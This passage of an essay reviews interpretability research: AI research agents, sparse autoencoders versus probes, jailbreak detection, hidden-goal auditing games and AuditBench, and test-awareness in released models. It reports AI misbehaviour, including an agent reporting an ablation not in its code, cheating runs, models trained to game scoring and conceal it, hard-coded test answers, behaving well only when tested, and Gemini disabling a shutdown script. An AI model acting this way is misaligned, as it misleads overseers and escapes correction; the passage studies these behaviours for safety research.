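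| Measure | Best agent | Features chosen by experts |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 65.8 | 85.6 |
| Telling the concept apart from similar texts | 92.9 | 98.9 |
| Steering the model's output towards the concept | 31.5 | 57.8 |

The agents were nearly as good as the experts at finding features that responded to a concept, but much worse at finding ones that changed what the model wrote. They often designed sensible comparisons and then misread the results. Their scores correlated closely with general ability (a rank correlation of 0.80), so stronger models will probably narrow the gap.

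Agents are already cheap enough to change how teams work. Goodfire sells a research agent called Silico for $1,000 a month. Balsam wants users to feel like a professor with a hundred graduate students, and he says the subscription covers five to ten autonomous experiments a week. That is roughly $25 to $45 per experiment.

Chenhao Tan argues that in 2025 the bottleneck in research moved from running experiments to reviewing and trusting them. In some cases an AI agent reported an ablation, a test that removes part of the network, that did not appear in its code. His group built another agent, MechEvalAgent, to check the code as well as the written report. According to *The Story is Not the Science* (2026), MechEvalAgent examined 30 pieces of research by people and AI and found 51 problems that human reviewers had missed. Tan admits that nobody yet knows how to evaluate the checking agent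 itself.

Time spent checking agents' work limits how much they can speed up research. Suppose, as a made-up example, that a researcher spends 80% of their time running experiments and the rest choosing problems and interpreting results. If agents ran all the experiments, the researcher could complete five times as many projects. If checking the agents' work took as long as choosing problems and interpreting results, the researcher could complete only 2.5 times as many. Cheaper agents can't raise output much further once people's time is the limit.

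New ideas may also remain scarce. In August 2026 Anthropic reported on agents that looked for ways to correct unsafe behaviour in models, a related kind of research. In one test, an agent took 60 hours or less to close 65% of the gap between an early model's safety score and a perfect score, while the released version closed 72%. But the agents mostly improved on published methods. On sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, 98% of their proposals used one known technique. Diario TI's *Un estudio de Anthropic explora cómo la IA puede mejorar la seguridad* adds that a later check found cheating in 39 of 1,601 runs (2.4%).

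Agents may make the shortage of supervisors worse. The organisations that MATS Research interviewed expected to need fewer junior people for technical work within two to five years. Senior engineers got more out of AI tools because they could recognise bad code, which juniors often accepted. If fewer trainees get jobs where they can gain experience, fewer will become supervisors. In the supervision model, halving the share of trainees who become supervisors from 10% to 5% cuts growth from 25% to 15% a year. Employers who replace juniors with agents could be short of people to check the agents' work a few years later, unless agents can check it themselves by then.

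## Whether the added effort produced more useful results

AI companies now use interpretability on models they release, but they rely mostly on simple methods, such as probes and steering, that predate the field's rapid growth. Sparse autoencoders, which took up much of the added effort, have usually performed worse than simpler methods in fair comparisons. It is harder to tell whether having more researchers led to more useful findings, because the methods and the models under study changed over the same years.

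### Why more papers need not mean more understanding

Researchers can publish steadily while improving a score that nobody has connected to a practical goal. Nanda and Smith gave their own Google DeepMind team as an example in the team's 2025 strategy post. The team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and measured progress by how accurately an autoencoder reconstructed a model's activations with a given number of active features. The scores improved, but the team couldn't say what a smaller error made possible. They were studying the method because it might make any activation interpretable, but they felt that in the first six months after *Towards monosemanticity* they had learned little about whether it could.

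Better evidence of progress would be a task on which interpretability tools outperform methods that take less work, or a finding that a company uses in a released system. An explanation that other researchers can reproduce would also count, even if it had no immediate use.

Attempts to replicate findings have had mixed results so far. The "previous-token head" did poorly when Haklay and colleagues retested it. Astral Codex Ten reports that teams who mapped the features of the same model got different maps. A feature that seemed to represent God responded to almost any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, and sometimes to unrelated text.

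### Early evidence from citations and a survey

Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues (2024), in *From Insights to Actions*, measured how much interpretability influenced other research on language processing. They collected 185,384 papers, made up of those published at two leading conferences, ACL and EMNLP, from 2018 to 2023 and those that cited them or were cited by them. They also surveyed 138 people, 61% of whom did not work on interpretability.

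Other researchers used the work. If one interpretability paper and one machine-translation paper from 2023 were picked at random, the interpretability paper had a 57% chance of having more citations. Most citations of interpretability papers came from outside the subfield. Of the 138 respondents who worked on other topics, 60% said interpretability had given them research ideas, and only 9 said it had no effect on their work.

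The evidence is weaker for the most important advances. Automatic citation labels showed no strong influence from any interpretability paper on 28 of the 50 most-cited papers on other topics. They showed a strong influence on the other 22, but this doesn't show that those papers would have turned out differently without it. Most respondents thought progress since 2019 would have been slower, but not impossible, without interpretability. Those who worked on interpretability or read the most about it rated its contribution lower than the others did.

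Mosbach and colleagues defined their subject broadly, as any work that aims to better understand how language systems behave or work internally. They also left out machine-learning conferences, forums and company websites, where the mechanistic community published most of its early results. Their findings therefore apply more to the older language-processing community than to mechanistic interpretability.

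*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* adds some cases where interpretability led to better models. The discovery of induction heads, for instance, helped researchers improve state space models, an alternative to the transformer. These are selected successes, so they show that interpretability can lead to better models but not how often it does. Most of the newer evidence comes from testing whether interpretability tools help with a particular task.

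### Detecting harmful requests

In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared how well sparse autoencoders and ordinary probes detected harmful requests, including those that contained a jailbreak (text meant to trick the model into complying). They trained the classifiers on 4,046 prompts. Some of the harmless prompts contained harmful text but asked for something innocent, such as a word count.

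The main test used 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with jailbreaks and disguises that the classifiers had never seen. The team expected sparse autoencoders to have an advantage here, because a classifier that used only a few meaningful features should be less likely to learn accidental patterns in the training data.

Given a random harmful prompt and a random harmless one from the unfamiliar set, the ordinary probe scored the harmful one higher more than 99.9% of the time. A classifier that used a single autoencoder feature couldn't fit the training data. One with about 20 features could, and it did well on new prompts of the same kind, but it was distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones. Training the autoencoder further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

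The autoencoder also seemed to lose relevant information. A probe trained on its reconstruction instead of the original activations scored 0.04 to 0.05 lower on the unfamiliar prompts, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

Sparse autoencoders did help the team find a flaw in the data. One of the best features for separating harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks, because only the harmless set contained questions. The team corrected the data before the final comparison. The correction probably also helped the ordinary probe, and to that extent the comparison understates what sparse autoencoders contributed.

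In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) ran a similar comparison on a wide variety of datasets and found that sparse autoencoders rarely outperformed simpler methods, which could also find flaws in data. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, the researchers say they were repeatedly fooled by promising results that disappeared once they looked for a strong simple method to compare against. They had wanted sparse autoencoders to do better, which makes the negative result more credible. The two studies are not fully independent, though, because Nanda and Senthooran Rajamanoharan worked on both. An Anthropic team that tried to detect biology-related misuse found that sparse autoencoders performed slightly better.

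### Searching for hidden goals

Anthropic tested interpretability in 2025 with an auditing game. One team trained a model to exploit flaws in how its answers were scored and to conceal that it was doing so. Four other teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it, and three found the hidden goal. Amodei wrote that some of the teams used interpretability tools productively.

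The game showed that people can find a hidden goal, but it is a poor measure of how much sparse autoencoders help. With only four teams, any difference between those with and without the tool could easily come from skill or luck. The same people also can't play again once they know the answer.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, avoided both problems by replacing the human teams with an AI agent. They trained 56 versions of a language model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and trained them not to disclose these behaviours. The agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and made ten guesses about its behaviour. The researchers repeated this 16 times per model for each tool, or 896 times per tool.

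The agent found the hidden behaviour in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone and in 58.0% with the best tool, which did not look inside the target model. This tool used a second language model to write many varied texts for the target model to continue outside the usual chat format, where the behaviour was more likely to show.

Tools that used the model's internals helped on only one of the four types of model. The next table shows the average change in success rate across five such tools, compared with ordinary chat.

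| How the model learned the behaviour | Milder training against confessing | Stronger training against confessing |
|---|---|---|
| From documents describing it | +6.7 points | −3.5 points |
| From example conversations | less than 1 point | −3.8 points |

Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any of the four types, although they helped with particular behaviours. In one model that was sceptical of AI regulation, they raised the agent's successes from 1 to 8 out of 16 runs, but the agent succeeded in 15 with the best tools that didn't use the model's internals.

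Part of the problem was that the agent often failed to use good evidence. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the expected test answers. The sparse autoencoder found features for the format of programming-contest inputs, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles. The agent was Haiku, a small model, and a more capable one might get more from the same tools.

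### Explaining ordinary behaviour

Training a behaviour into a model can leave obvious traces, so interpretability tools that succeed on such models may not work on behaviour that arises naturally. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested these tools on natural behaviour. In one example, Google's Gemma model misread a short piece of code and gave the wrong range for a random number in 26 of 30 attempts. The parameter names "max" and "min" had evidently misled the model, because it made the error only once in 30 attempts after the researchers changed them to "a" and "b".

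The team used an AI agent to collect thousands of such cases and asked Claude Opus 4.8 to predict whether a given edit to the prompt would change the behaviour. "Yes" was correct if the edit changed how often the behaviour occurred by at least 50 percentage points, and "no" was correct if the change was at most 15 points. Opus predicted either from the conversation alone or with one of three tools that read the target model's activations. One tool was a sparse autoencoder, and the other two described activations in ordinary language.

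None of the tools improved the predictions. Replacing Opus with models from OpenAI and Google made no difference, and neither did having Claude Fable 5 spend a night trying to improve how each tool was used. The tools usually detected both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but not the causal link between them. That link appeared in the output of one language-based tool for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered.

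Karvonen and colleagues didn't allow tools that change the model's activations, because using them would come close to running the experiment that Opus was supposed to predict. This ruled out activation patching and other causal methods, which are central to the narrow technical definition of mechanistic interpretability. The test is strong evidence against relying on tools that only read activations, but it provides little evidence about the rest of the field.

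Some researchers defend these tools as a source of hypotheses to test. The team looked at four published cases in which one of the language-based tools had supplied a hypothesis. In one case, a model answered an English question in Russian because its training data contained translated questions with untranslated answers. Opus could guess the cause in all four cases from a description of the behaviour alone.

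### Assessing released models

The best practical result comes from Anthropic's assessment of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in September 2025. In the company's existing tests, the model's rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly fallen to 0%. But Sonnet 4.5 had become much better at recognising tests, and it behaved well when it noticed one. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic found a direction in the model's activations that represented being tested, and when they subtracted it, the rate rose to about 8%.

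Better test questions would have been a poor substitute, because tests that a capable model can't recognise are very hard to write. The 8% is still not a reliable estimate of how the model behaves in normal use, because changing activations can have side effects. Several other directions also stopped the model from mentioning that it was in a test, but did not make it misbehave.

The direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts. Sparse autoencoders did no better, despite the field's years of work on them. Nanda and Smith take this as evidence for trying the simplest method first. When Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down, their own team started by reading the model's written reasoning, which suggested that conflicting instructions had confused it. Once they made clear in the prompt that shutdown took priority, the model always complied.

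Anthropic continued to use interpretability in 2026. According to Karvonen and colleagues, it used the tools in its June report on Claude Mythos 5 to look for thoughts the model didn't express, such as suspecting that it was being tested or reasoning about how it would be graded. Nobody could check the results independently, and Anthropic hedged most of them. According to Lindsey, the team now investigates incidents that include cyberattacks Claude carried out on real systems. Google DeepMind's probes for misuse of Gemini are another practical application.

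Simple alternatives to interpretability, such as reading a model's written reasoning, may become less effective. Lindsey writes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than an earlier model's. If models write down less of what drives their behaviour, tools for examining their internals could become more valuable even if the tools don't improve.

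### Amodei's target for 2027

Amodei argued in 2025 that interpretability was in a race with AI capabilities and that companies, universities and governments should devote more resources to it. Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He was prepared to bet strongly that it would work as a kind of brain scan for AI within five to ten years, but he worried that extremely powerful systems could arrive first, in 2026 or 2027. He thought even partial progress would help, because each advance makes it easier to diagnose a model's faults.

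The 2027 goal looks distant. Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion concepts, so those features could be 3% of the total or less. On the hardest models in AuditBench, the agent found the hidden behaviour in only 22% of runs, averaged across all tools. Anthropic may have better tools and investigators than those in the benchmark, but its interpretability team has since moved away from seeking the full understanding that Amodei hoped for.

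Missing the target would not refute Amodei's case for investment, because better tools are needed even more if powerful AI is close and nobody can reliably detect its faults. That need does not show that more money would produce the tools, and his essay's main evidence that it would is the progress made up to 2025.

### Pragmatic and ambitious research

Because Nanda was pessimistic about complete reverse engineering, Wiblin wrote after interviewing him that the field's most ambitious vision "is probably dead". Nanda and Smith want researchers to choose a problem that matters for safety, find a task on which they can measure progress, and use whatever method works. They consider full reverse engineering one of several approaches that might work, and think it should also have to show results on such tasks.

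Critics reply that this standard favours quick results over understanding. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that people compare interpretability research with methods that don't require the extra work of studying a model's internals. As a result, work that improves understanding but loses the comparison disappears. Another critic, commenting on the post by Nanda and Smith, argued that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted the uses of their theories.

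Nanda and Smith's approach leaves room for curiosity. They suggest exploring freely for a fixed period, ideally about two weeks, and then testing the insight with a prediction. Understanding can also be the task, as in the auditing game. This answers much of the objection, but it doesn't help research that might need ten years to make a testable prediction.

Leo Gao of OpenAI defends the aim of full understanding in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Gao compares pragmatic research to fixing software by changing settings until it works, without learning when the fix will fail. Someone who knows why a safety method works has a better chance of predicting whether it will work on a very different future model.

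Gao also points to measurable progress. In 2022 researchers explained a simple language behaviour with a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads, which together had over 1,500 channels. Gao's team has since explained behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. Their test was also slightly stricter, since they replaced the activity of everything outside the circuit with its average over general text instead of over examples of the same task. However, Gao's team trained new models designed to have simple circuits, while the earlier researchers studied an existing model. By Gao's own account, every existing method still scores zero on the strictest tests researchers can devise.

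One critic replied that no person could hold all the detail of a large model in mind. To answer even one question with certainty, researchers would have to rule out hidden structure everywhere else in the network. Networks also compensate when researchers disable a part, which makes experiments hard to interpret. The critic saw little difference between pragmatic research and work that aims only to give more reliable answers than simpler methods do.

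A supporter of Gao's view argued that the pragmatic approach has a limit. If developers train a model until a probe stops detecting deception, the model may learn to hide the signal and keep deceiving. A fuller understanding of the model could let them find and correct the cause of the deception instead. This is a good reason to continue some ambitious research, but nobody has yet demonstrated this kind of correction on a leading model.

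Outside critics such as Astral Codex Ten complain that attempts to use feature maps for practical work such as lie detection have generally failed to beat simpler methods. Tests of sparse autoencoders support this. The best reply is that these tools are better at finding things nobody was looking for. Researchers studying false answers, for example, came across features that respond to whether a model recognises a name. By changing those features, they could make the model invent facts about an unfamiliar person or refuse an easy question about a familiar one. Astral Codex Ten also says the field is starting to feel exciting again.

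### Whether the field has too many people

Nanda's claim that interpretability attracts too many safety researchers is about the value of one more person, not about whether the field is useful. Suppose that the value of the work in an area grows with the logarithm of the number of people n:

V(n) = a ln n, so one more person adds about a/n,

where a measures how important and how solvable the area's problems are. If interpretability had 500 people and another area had 100, a newcomer would add five times as much in the other area if a were the same for both. Interpretability would have to be five times as promising to make up for this. The numbers are invented, and returns may not be logarithmic, but the argument allows interpretability to be both valuable and overcrowded.

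The strongest reply is that people can't simply be moved between areas. Nanda himself thinks many interpretability researchers would not otherwise work on safety. The argument for shifting effort to other areas applies better to newcomers who would be equally willing to study scalable oversight or AI control.

Whether the field is overcrowded also depends on what newcomers work on. Smith and colleagues suspected only that the field had invested too much in sparse autoencoders. They still saw a place for people studying the method's limits, and they expected probes to have many practical uses. Someone who joins an interpretability team in 2026 to investigate incidents is not adding to the overinvestment in sparse autoencoders.

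### What can be inferred about returns to effort

An ideal measure of returns would compare the field's results with what a smaller field would have produced from the same models. No such comparison exists. A simple formula shows why the historical record can't replace it:

growth in results = growth in effort × growth in productivity ÷ growth in difficulty,

where each term is the factor by which a quantity rose. If effort rose 16-fold and useful results only fourfold, productivity must have fallen to a quarter relative to difficulty. Newcomers might have duplicated each other's work, or the models might have become four times as hard to explain. The totals would be the same in both cases, and nobody has an agreed way to count useful results in the first place.

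Some successes depended more on better models than on a larger field. Lindsey's team couldn't have corrected for Sonnet 4.5's awareness of tests if models had still been unable to recognise tests. But Anthropic also needed people who knew how to work with activations, and the field's growth probably made them easier to find.

Comparing methods within the field is more informative. Sparse autoencoders received far more effort than steering with a single pair of prompts, yet they did no better on Sonnet 4.5. They also did worse than probes at detecting harmful requests. On well-defined tasks like these, that effort has brought little benefit so far. The negative results had some value because they led DeepMind's team to move people to other work. The benefits of exploratory research could take longer to appear and are much harder to measure.

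Future progress will be easier to measure because Sheshadri and colleagues have released their 56 models. Researchers could test old and new tools on the same models with the same investigator agent, so differences in the models or the agent wouldn't affect the comparison. A higher score for the new tools would show that they were better, but not whether it took hundreds of people to improve them.
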